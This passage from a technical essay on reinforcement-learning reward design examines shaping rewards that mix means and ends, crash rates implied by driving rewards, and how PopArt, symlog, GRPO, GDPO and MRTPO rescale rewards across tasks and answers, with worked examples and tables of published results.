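Being at the instrumental goal is almost as valuable as being at the terminal goal, because the terminal goal is one step away. A reward conflates means and ends, in the definition used by Marklund and colleagues, if it is a mixture of true reward and value, apart from its scale and an added constant:

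(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. With the figures above, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. Their main theorem is that even slight conflation traps the agent if M is large enough and ε small enough. An agent that maximises the conflated reward then earns −1 per step under the true reward.

The same values would do no harm if they were used as potentials. With no discount, the bonus for staying at the instrumental goal would be 18.6 − 18.6 = 0 per step, so the agent would still lose 1 on each step there and would move on. The agent gets stuck only when it can collect the value repeatedly by staying in place.

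### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers who write a reward by hand can avoid this mistake if they know about it, but many rewards now come from models trained on people's choices between two short pieces of behaviour. Training usually fits the rewards to these choices, on the assumption that people compare only the rewards within each piece.

People also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them more, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues therefore model a person who judges each piece of behaviour by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. They proved that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the person compares single moves from the same starting point, the comparisons link all states, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

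This happens because both moves start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels out and only the difference in value between the two end states influences the choice. The training program wrongly treats that difference in value as a difference in reward. In the three-state example, with ε = 1/100, an agent that maximises this learned reward gets stuck whenever M is greater than about 1.01. With longer pieces of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

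Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems about getting stuck cover only this one environment, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely repeat what people really want but can easily linger just short of it. The example also depends on the agent maximizing its long-run average reward. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of +1 at the instrumental goal, staying there forever would be worth 10 and moving on would be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so it would move on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would stay.

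Some evidence comes from agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018, using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key, and finishing the level ended the game. One agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A video of the run shows high learned reward as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation, though one game isn't enough to establish how common the problem is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives more general conditions under which a very capable agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes does catastrophic harm.

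### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Rewards written by hand for serious tasks also mix means with ends. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars with reinforcement learning, nearly all from respected journals or conferences. In 13 of them, the reward clearly included shaping. For instance, researchers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

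They then examined what the rewards implied about safety by imagining two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which they could work out both returns, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

For rewards that passed this test, they calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Bowling and colleagues' theorem fixes utilities with the same kind of break-even comparison. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip has a return of 100, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −900. Driving and staying parked break even at a 90% chance of success, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0. At that rate, a car completes nine trips for every crash. If the crash happens 5 kilometres into a trip, the car drives 95 kilometres per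 crash. Under this reward, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked for any car that crashes less often than that.

Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but the gap is so large that a better one would hardly change the result. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less. Knox and colleagues also added up rewards without discounting, although most of the researchers had discounted them in training.

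The researchers very probably did not want such cars. One defence of their rewards is that a realistic penalty for crashes would teach an untrained car never to move, since at first it crashes almost every time it tries. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and recommend that designers write down the true penalty separately, begin training with a smaller one and raise it to the true figure as the car improves. Designers could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

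All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had arrived at their published rewards by trial and error, adjusting them until the car drove satisfactorily. A crash penalty chosen this way depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training, and it need not reflect how bad anyone thinks a crash is.

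## One agent, many games: rescaling scores in different units

In a single task, the scale of the rewards affects learning but not which policy is best, and a designer can usually correct for it by changing the learning rate. When one network learns several tasks, a single learning rate can't correct for differences in scale between them, and the size of each task's rewards helps determine which tasks the network learns well.

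Suppose a network has a fixed capacity to divide between two tasks. With a share x of the capacity for the first task and 1 − x for the second, it scores √x on the first and c√(1 − x) on the second. The number c reflects only the units in which the second task counts its points. Training aims for the highest total:

√x + c√(1 − x)

Giving the first task more capacity raises its score at a rate of 1/(2√x) and lowers the second task's score at a rate of c/(2√(1 − x)). The total score is highest where the two rates are equal, at x = 1/(1 + c²).

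| c | Best share for the first task | First score, as % of its maximum | Second score, as % of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10% | 99.5% |

If the second task awards ten points where it used to award one, the first task loses nearly all its capacity. But c doesn't change either task's own optimum. A network that learned only the first task would still use x = 1, and one that learned only the second would still use x = 0.

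Hessel and colleagues point out that training on several games can be treated as one large decision process whose state includes the game being played. A network with enough capacity could play every game as well as possible, and that policy would still be optimal if one game's rewards were multiplied by 10. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and larger rewards produce larger updates, so the games with the largest returns have the most influence on the shared weights.

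### Counting rewards instead of adding them

DQN (2015) used a separate network for each game but the same settings for all of them. To make the shared settings work, its designers clipped both the rewards and the errors used to correct the network. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that clipping is harmless in Pong, where all rewards are already in the range from −1 to +1.

In most Atari games, every nonzero reward has a magnitude of at least 1. If the rewards are also positive, clipping turns each of them into 1, so their sum is the number of rewards the agent received. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, 25 pellets are worth 250 points, and so are five pellets and a 200-point ghost. After clipping, the 25 pellets are worth 25, while the five pellets and the ghost are worth 6.

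Van Hasselt and colleagues compared agents trained on clipped rewards with agents trained on full points using their method, PopArt. They again trained a separate agent for each game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent scored 2,711 points on average, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964. A human player scored 6,952.

In the shooting game Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored 8,339 points and the PopArt agent 4,870. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points at once and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. With that short horizon, training on rewards that misstated the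 game's points led to a higher score. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero.

Clipping also doesn't give games equal influence on a shared network, because some games give rewards much more often than others. With a discount factor of 0.99, a game that gives a clipped reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, while a game that gives one every hundred steps has an average return of about 1. The first game can therefore produce much larger updates.

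### How PopArt works

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The targets are the returns that the value network learns to predict. The program keeps a running mean μ and a running spread σ (the standard deviation) of these returns, and updates them after each new return G:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG², with σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here ν is a running average of the squared returns, and β is a small number that sets how fast the statistics change. The network learns to predict the normalised return (G − μ)/σ, which is usually modest in size. To get a prediction in points, the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

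This creates a problem whenever μ and σ change. The same network output then stands for a different number of points, so every prediction changes, including those that were already right. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network, which multiplies the features from earlier layers by weights W and adds a constant b. If the new statistics are μ′ and σ′, the new last layer is

W′ = σW/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

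Suppose the last layer has one input f, and the agent's returns have grown so much that μ rises from 10 to 50 and σ from 5 to 20. (In practice each change is much smaller.)

| | Before | After, with adjustment | After, without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ and σ | 10 and 5 | 50 and 20 | 50 and 20 |
| W and b | 2 and −1 | 0.5 and −2.25 | 2 and −1 |
| Prediction where f = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Prediction where f = 1.5 | 20 | 20 | 90 |

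The adjustment leaves both predictions unchanged. If the agent now gets a return of 60 from the state where f = 1.5, its prediction was 40 points too low, but the network learns from an error of 40/20 = 2.

Van Hasselt and colleagues used a simple prediction task to test how much the adjustment mattered. A network had to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed a small step size to limit the disruption from the rare large number, so it learned slowly. With normalisation but no adjustment, it learned faster, but each large number spoiled its predictions for the small ones. It did much better with both normalisation and the adjustment.

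In the Atari experiments with a separate agent for each game, PopArt also made update sizes more similar across games. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size in each game. Across 95% of the games, these sizes differed by a factor of more than a million with raw points, almost ten thousand with clipped rewards, and less than a hundred with PopArt.

### One network for 57 games

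Hessel and colleagues extended PopArt to a single network that learns many games at once. Each game has its own μ, σ and value output, but all games share one policy, which must infer the game from the screen. They added PopArt to an existing agent, IMPALA, and tested it on 57 Atari games and on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks set in three-dimensional worlds. They reported scores on a scale where 0% is a random player's score and 100% is a human's.

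| | IMPALA | IMPALA with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Atari, raw points (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| DeepMind Lab (mean, with each task capped at 100%) | 58.4% | 72.8% |

With raw points, IMPALA without PopArt learned nothing in at least half the games. PopArt also nearly doubled the median score when rewards were already clipped, which is consistent with clipping leaving differences in how often games give rewards. The gain came from the normalisation, not from the capacity that separate value outputs add to the network, because a version of IMPALA with separate outputs and no normalisation did slightly worse than the original.

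Training on the games' raw points instead of clipped rewards didn't raise the median score, but it lets the agent learn from differences that matter within a game, such as how many more points a ghost is worth than a pellet.

### An exchange rate that nobody chose

Van Hasselt and Hessel describe PopArt as scaling scores so that the agent judges the games to be of "equal learning value". What this means for the policy follows from the update. In the policy gradient, PopArt replaces the advantage with

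(G − μ)/σ − normalised prediction = (G − predicted return)/σ

The mean cancels out of the advantages, so for the policy, PopArt only divides each game's advantages by that game's σ. While the statistics stay fixed, this has the same effect as training on the sum of all the games' scores, each divided by its own σ, so the σs determine how much a point in one game counts relative to a point in another.

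If σ is 5 in Bowling and 1,000 in Crazy Climber, one point in Bowling counts as much as 200 points in Crazy Climber. These values are illustrative, but real statistics differ by similar amounts. Hessel and colleagues report that the mean return in Crazy Climber rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never exceeded 15.

The rate changes as the agent learns. Suppose that σ in Crazy Climber was 10 early in training, when the agent could barely play, and that σ in Bowling was 5 throughout. A point in Bowling was then worth two points in Crazy Climber, and later it was worth 200. In both Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the statistics changed by several orders of magnitude during training. In Q*bert they also followed the agent's temporary setbacks, so a point counted for more whenever the agent played worse. The program therefore never settles on one weighted sum of scores to maximise. (Human responses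 to reward also adapt to the range of rewards on offer.)

Luck also adds to the spread. Suppose a coin toss added or removed 100 points at the end of each game of Bowling. The agent can't affect the coin, so the best way to play would stay the same. But leaving discounting aside, σ would rise from 5 to about 100, and each point the agent could earn by skill would count about a twentieth as much in training.

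So σ depends on how many points a game awards, how well the agent currently plays and how much chance is involved, but not on how much anyone cares about the game. Hessel and colleagues write of "equally important" tasks, which is a convention of the field rather than a finding about the games. *T3S* (2026), which presents a method for robot tasks such as opening doors and closing windows, follows the same convention.

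PopArt doesn't force this choice on designers. Van Hasselt and colleagues presented normalisation as a way to separate a quantity's size from its importance, so that designers could weight each quantity by its importance. Such weights mean little before normalisation. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which each action earns rewards for two objectives. With equal weights, the agent chose a compromise between them. When the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20 and left the weights alone, the agent switched to the best action for the first objective, and it chose that action even with weights meant to favour the second.

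The objectives in that example conflict because a single action has to serve both, not because capacity is limited. In the paper's method, designers specify how far each objective may move the policy in one update, and the program finds the scale that produces this. Multiplying the rewards by 20 then made no difference. But designers are now choosing how much each objective influences training, and it isn't obvious how much of one outcome they would be giving up for another.

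### Percentages of human performance

To compare agents across games, researchers need another exchange rate. The usual one, which van Hasselt and colleagues and Hessel and colleagues both use, is

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

The absolute value of the denominator is the number of points that counts as 100%, and it varies enormously between games. The table uses van Hasselt and colleagues' scores for agents trained on one game each.

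| Game | Points that count as 100% | Agent with clipped rewards | Agent with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 12 | 763% | 827% |
| Video Pinball | 1,411 | 20,814% | 2,837% |
| Private Eye | 69,546 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In Video Pinball, the human player scored only 1,411 points more than the random player, which scored over 16,000. That small margin makes each point an agent earns in the game count for a lot. In a plain average over 57 games, the gap between the PopArt agent and the clipped agent in Video Pinball alone would account for 315 percentage points. In Private Eye, the PopArt agent scored more than twice as much as the clipped agent, but this would hardly affect the average.

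Researchers often report medians to avoid such distortions, or cap each task at 100%, as Hessel and colleagues did for DeepMind Lab. But a median of 110% means only that the agent scored at least 110% in half of the games, and it could have failed completely in many of the others. Capped scores leave out any improvement beyond the human score.

The practice continues in robotics. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) rescale each robot arm's score relative to two reference scores, one from a random policy and the other from an expert or the best agent trained on that task alone. With a stronger expert, each unit of reward would add less to the rescaled score, even if the task mattered as much as before.

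Evaluation also rescales scores differently from training. PopArt divides by the spread of the agent's own returns, while the final score divides by the gap between a human's score and a random player's. Neither method is based on how many points in one game would make up for a loss in another.

### Whether there was a common unit to lose

A defender of PopArt can reply that rescaling loses no information about worth, because points in Boxing and points in Crazy Climber never had a common unit. Training on raw points treats a point in one game as equal to a point in the other, but that equivalence comes from how different programmers decided to keep score, so there is no reason to prefer it to PopArt's scaling.

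For Atari, this reply is convincing. The researchers wanted an agent that plays many games well, and probably had no view on how much Boxing performance to give up for better play in Crazy Climber. Bowling and colleagues' theorem also supports this reply. It does not fix the scale of each reward, so two rewards that express preferences about separate games do not determine how to trade one game off against the other. Only further preferences, about gambles that involve both games, could determine that.

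Points within one game share a unit, and clipping discards it by making a ghost worth the same as a pellet. PopArt changes only how games compare with each other, because it divides all of a game's returns by the same σ. At any given moment, a 200-point ghost still counts as much as twenty 10-point pellets.

Rescaling each task's rewards can do harm when the tasks share a unit. A company might train one system to run two warehouses and reward it with each warehouse's profit in pounds. If returns have a spread of £10,000 at the large warehouse and £100 at the small one, PopArt makes £1 at the small warehouse count as much as £100 at the large one. Where the two compete for the network's capacity, training would favour a change that gains £1 at the small warehouse and loses £50 at the large one. The original rewards correctly counted a pound the same at both warehouses, and the normalisation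 removed that equality. A similar problem may arise when developers normalise rewards for language models, which train on many kinds of task.

The company could restore the exchange rate by giving the large warehouse a hundred times the weight, but then the system might learn very little about the small one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the company cares about the small warehouse for reasons other than this year's profit. Even where no common unit exists, a network has to divide its limited capacity among its tasks, so designers who set no weights still accept some exchange rate.

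### Logarithms and categories

Newer methods change how a network predicts large numbers. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, which used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to finding diamonds in Minecraft. Each task had its own agent, so the tasks did not compete for a shared network, but the method still had to handle rewards of very different sizes.

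For some predictions, the network learns a compressed version of the target, which the program converts back afterwards:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

| Points | Clipped | symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 |
| 200 | 1 | 5.30 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 |

Unlike clipping, symlog keeps these numbers distinct and can be reversed exactly. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), adds that symlog needs no running statistics and no adjustment of the network's weights when extreme values appear.

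But logarithms can distort predictions of uncertain rewards. Suppose an action yields 1,600 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The average reward is 800 points, but the average of the two symlog values is 3.69, which converts back to 39 points. An agent that relied on this prediction would prefer a guaranteed 40 points to the gamble.

For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore has the network predict probabilities for a fixed list of values, called bins, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. The prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose two neighbouring bins are at 6.4 and 19.1 points, and another two neighbours are at 1,096 and 2,980. To represent a return of 10, the training program puts 72% of the probability on 6.4 and 28% on 19.1. To represent 1,600, it puts 73% on 1,096 and 27% on 2,980. The network learns to match these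 percentages, so the size of an update doesn't depend on whether the return was 10 or 1,600. For the gamble, it learns to put half the probability on zero and half on the two bins around 1,600, which gives the correct average of 800.

This solves the problem of scale for the value network but not for the policy, whose updates still grow with the advantage. DreamerV3 therefore also divides returns by their range, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile so that a few extreme results don't distort it. It never divides by less than 1. Hafner and colleagues explain that the standard deviation can be close to zero where rewards are rare, so dividing by it would turn tiny random differences into large updates. With this limit, units matter again when the range is below 1. The agent has less reason to stop exploring in a task with returns between 0 and 0.01 than in the same task with returns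 between 0 and 1.

When several games share one policy, these measures are not always enough. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) extended DreamerV3 to learn six Atari games one after another while retaining the earlier ones. The games with the largest returns dominated the updates, and learning suffered in the others. *ARROW* therefore gave each game a scale, based on the results of agents trained on that game alone, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. One point in Boxing thus counts as much as 1,000 in Crazy Climber. Unlike PopArt's rate, these scales are set before training and do not change, though they too depend on how many points agents tend to score.

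### Many tasks for one robot

Predicting values as categories is now common when one network learns several tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted for value networks that learn from stored experience. According to *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger rewards can dominate a shared value network that learns from squared errors, and predicting categories and normalising rewards each reduce this effect.

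High-scoring tasks can still affect the network more than low-scoring ones when it predicts returns as probabilities over categories. Many systems space the categories evenly over a fixed range. If they are 10 points apart, a return of 1 in a low-scoring task moves only 10% of the probability from the category at 0 to the one at 10, while a return of 1,000 in another task moves all of it to a distant category. This is one reason to combine categories with normalisation or to space them unevenly.

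In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one network on up to 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, such as walking, crawling and balancing. They used categories without normalising rewards. Their agent, EZ-M, plans by searching through the predictions of a learned model. It solved or matched the best known results on 7 of 9 tasks without hand control and 10 of 14 with it. EZ-M has 16 million parameters, while the strongest earlier multi-task system has about a billion. Performance improved as the number of tasks trained together rose from one to four to nine.

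Liu and colleagues did not test EZ-M without categories, so the results don't show how much the categories contributed to its success. Other parts of the system also keep large rewards from dominating. During its search, EZ-M rescales each action's predicted return to between 0 and 1, and its policy then learns to imitate the action the search selects. An action that is better by 1 point can therefore affect the policy about as much as one that is better by 1,000.

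EZ-M stores each task's experience separately and draws from all the stores in controlled proportions. With a single store, tasks that were easier or had larger rewards would tend to crowd out the rest. Removing the separate stores hurt performance more than removing any other part the researchers tested. The proportions also weight the tasks against each other, since a task that supplies more examples has more influence on the shared network. Designers who cared more about walking than crawling could raise the share of walking examples without changing either reward.

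## Reward normalisation in the training of language models

PopArt rescales the rewards of each game separately. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers use to train language models on questions with checkable answers, rescales the rewards for each question separately. How strongly a correct answer changes the model therefore depends on how often the model already gets that question right.

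### Answers compared with one another

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper way to obtain a baseline. Earlier systems trained a value network, usually about as large as the language model itself, which took a lot of memory and computing time. Accurate predictions were also hard to learn, because the network had to make one at every token although the reward usually came only at the end. GRPO instead uses the mean reward μ of a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in the original experiments. The training program subtracts μ from each answer's reward Rᵢ, as in the earlier example of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

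Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a fraction p of the group is correct. The mean is then p. Correct answers lie 1 − p above it and wrong ones p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing by its square root gives

- correct answer: (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)
- wrong answer: −p/√(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

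| Share of the group that is correct | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | −3 |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in every row, but its advantage is nine times as large in the first row as in the last. The advantage measures how surprising a result is given the model's other attempts at the same question, not how much the answer is worth. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs the right figure just as much whether the model usually gets it right or wrong. If all eight answers earn the same reward, σ is zero and the program makes no update, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

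Raising the reward for a question doesn't make it count for more in training. Suppose a designer considers a question about drug doses ten times as important as a puzzle and gives 10 for a correct answer instead of 1. Each reward's difference from the mean becomes ten times as large, but so does the standard deviation it is divided by, so the advantages stay the same. To make the question count for more, the designer has to multiply its advantages after the normalisation or include more questions like it.

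### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation of each question's rewards in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, because it weights questions by difficulty. Researchers had long normalised advantages, but usually over a whole batch, with the same factor for every question. GRPO uses a different factor for each question, which changes their relative weights. Questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right have a small standard deviation and gain weight.

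Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), an alternative to GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, σ. It also drops GRPO's division by the length of each answer, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Under GRPO, a penalty on a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens lowers the probability of each token a tenth as strongly as the same penalty on an answer of 100 tokens. Models trained with Dr. GRPO stopped writing ever longer wrong answers and reasoned about as well as before. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so this result is little evidence about the effect of dividing by σ.

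*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, illustrates the criticism with a group split seven to one, and concludes that GRPO puts most emphasis on questions that are almost decided. That is true of single answers but not of the question as a whole, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make clear. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Correct answers make up a fraction p of the group and have an advantage of (1 − p)/σ, so they contribute p(1 − p)/σ times s₊ to the average update. Wrong answers contribute the same multiple of s₋ with a minus sign. Since p(1 − p) = σ², the update for the question is

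- with GRPO: σ(s₊ − s₋)
- with Dr. GRPO: σ²(s₊ − s₋)

| Group of eight | Advantage of the rarer answer with GRPO | Multiplier with GRPO | Multiplier with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | ±1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of one, 1 of the other | ±2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| All the same | none | 0 | 0 |

With both methods, the model learns most from evenly split questions, as long as s₊ − s₋ is similar across questions. The lopsided question's multiplier is 66% of the evenly split question's with GRPO, and 44% with Dr. GRPO.

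With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average pass rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at a pass rate of 5% and 2 at 50%. Suppose a change to the network would raise one question's pass rate from 5% to 6% and lower another's from 50% to 48%. The average pass rate would fall, but the average that GRPO maximises would rise, because the gain of 0.044 on the first question outweighs the loss of 0.040 on the second. GRPO therefore affects how much a gain on one question counts against a loss on another, much as the choice of units did in the two-task capacity example.

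To estimate how much this matters, Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update with Dr. GRPO and 24.7% with GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% with Dr. GRPO and 17.0% with GRPO.

The difference is smaller because small groups seldom contain a rare success. When the pass rate is 5%, the formula gives a correct answer an advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight the advantage can't exceed 2.65, because a single success raises the mean to 12.5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this kind of error, which arises because only groups with both right and wrong answers produce an update. Dividing by σ rescales the error but doesn't remove it. In Bay and Yearick's data, 44%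 of groups of eight would have answers that were all right or all wrong. A method called DAPO discards such groups and samples more.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) argue for keeping the division by σ because it speeds up learning by adapting the step size for each question to how sharply the gradient changes there. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. In their experiments on mathematics problems, however, the difference between the normalisation schemes was no longer statistically detectable in a 7-billion-parameter model.

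GRPO also did better on hard questions in Bay and Yearick's simulation. The quarter of questions that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But each of the 6,000 questions had its own adjustable number, so progress on one question could not lower the pass rate on another. Some of the gap may come from GRPO's larger steps. At a given learning rate, dividing by σ makes every step at least twice as large, because σ is never above 0.5.

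Calling the weighting a "bias" assumes that the average pass rate is the right target. That average is also a weighting, because it counts every question in the dataset equally, and a dataset may hold a thousand algebra problems and ten probability problems simply because algebra problems were easier to find. Bay and Yearick conclude that the choice depends on whether developers most want a high average, progress on hard questions or efficient training.

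### Several rewards for one answer

Developers often want an answer to meet several requirements, such as a correct result, a set format and a limited length. They usually add up the rewards for these requirements and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, showed that this discards information.

Suppose a group has two answers, and each answer receives two rewards of 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. These figures use the sample standard deviation, as the paper does, which is slightly larger than the one used earlier. GRPO therefore reinforces an answer that meets both requirements no more strongly than an answer that meets only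 one, because of the same cancellation that made a reward of 10 equivalent to a reward of 1.

GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, because the answers differ on one reward, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. GDPO then divides all advantages by their spread over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

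Separate normalisation also introduces an exchange rate between the rewards, as a group of four answers illustrates. The figures leave out the final division.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Under GDPO, the correct answer scores higher than the well-formatted ones here only because correctness is rarer in this group. If the two columns of rewards were swapped, A would be the only well-formatted answer and would get 0.63, while the correct answers B and C would get 0.37, even though nobody had decided that format should matter more in that group.

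GDPO also separates fewer cases than Liu, Dong and colleagues claim. They write that it would give non-zero advantages to three answers that each earn a total of 1, two by meeting the first requirement and one by meeting the second. With equal weights, however, the first two answers get +0.58 for the first reward and −0.58 for the second, and the third gets −1.15 and +1.15, so all three sums are zero.

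In the first experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to call external tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. The results are averages over five runs.

| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row is evidence against simply dropping the division by σ. The reward for the right call ranged from −3 to 3, while the reward for format was 0 or 1. When the answers in a group differ only in format, dividing by σ enlarges that small difference, which may be why the model never learned the format without the division.

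The second experiment rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for using at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a demanding school competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time before training. GRPO reduced this to 10.8% and GDPO to 6.5%. Accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO. GDPO's advantage was less consistent in larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of the five sets of problems, though it stayed within the limit more often with GDPO on all five.

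Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried to prioritise correctness by lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, but this hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. They explain that the model learns to maximise whichever reward is easier. GRPO's formula is probably part of the reason. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they differ only in the length reward, and dividing by σ cancels its weight. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they do not cancel in this way, but lowering the length weight had little effect with GDPO either.

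Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than adjusting the reward weights. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit. A short wrong answer no longer earns more than a long wrong one, so the reward directly reflects the designers' priority of correctness over brevity.

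### Rewards for the tokens they concern

GDPO still gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although most requirements concern only a few tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a database query. The query has the right format and runs, but it uses "at least" where the question calls for "more than". The penalty for the wrong result applies to the correct parts of the query as much as to the mistake, and the credit for good format also goes to the mistake.

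Their method, MRTPO, finds the relevant tokens by having the model reread its own answer. For each reward, the program runs the model over the answer twice, with and without the information that the checker used, such as an error message or the correct query. It then measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. If q is this change at one token and q̄ is its average over the answer, the program multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by

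(1 − β) + β × q/q̄

where β is the share of the advantage that depends on relevance. The multipliers average 1, so each reward has the same total influence on the answer as before.

In an example with β = 0.5, a four-token answer has an advantage of +1.2 for format and −1 for the result. The first token, a formatting tag, gets 70% of the relevance for format, and the last token, the wrong operator, gets 70% of the relevance for the result. In each case, the other three tokens get 10% each.

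| | Formatting tag | Correct part | Correct part | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| MRTPO | +1.58 | +0.14 | +0.14 | −1.06 |

GDPO makes the wrong operator more likely, while MRTPO makes it less likely.

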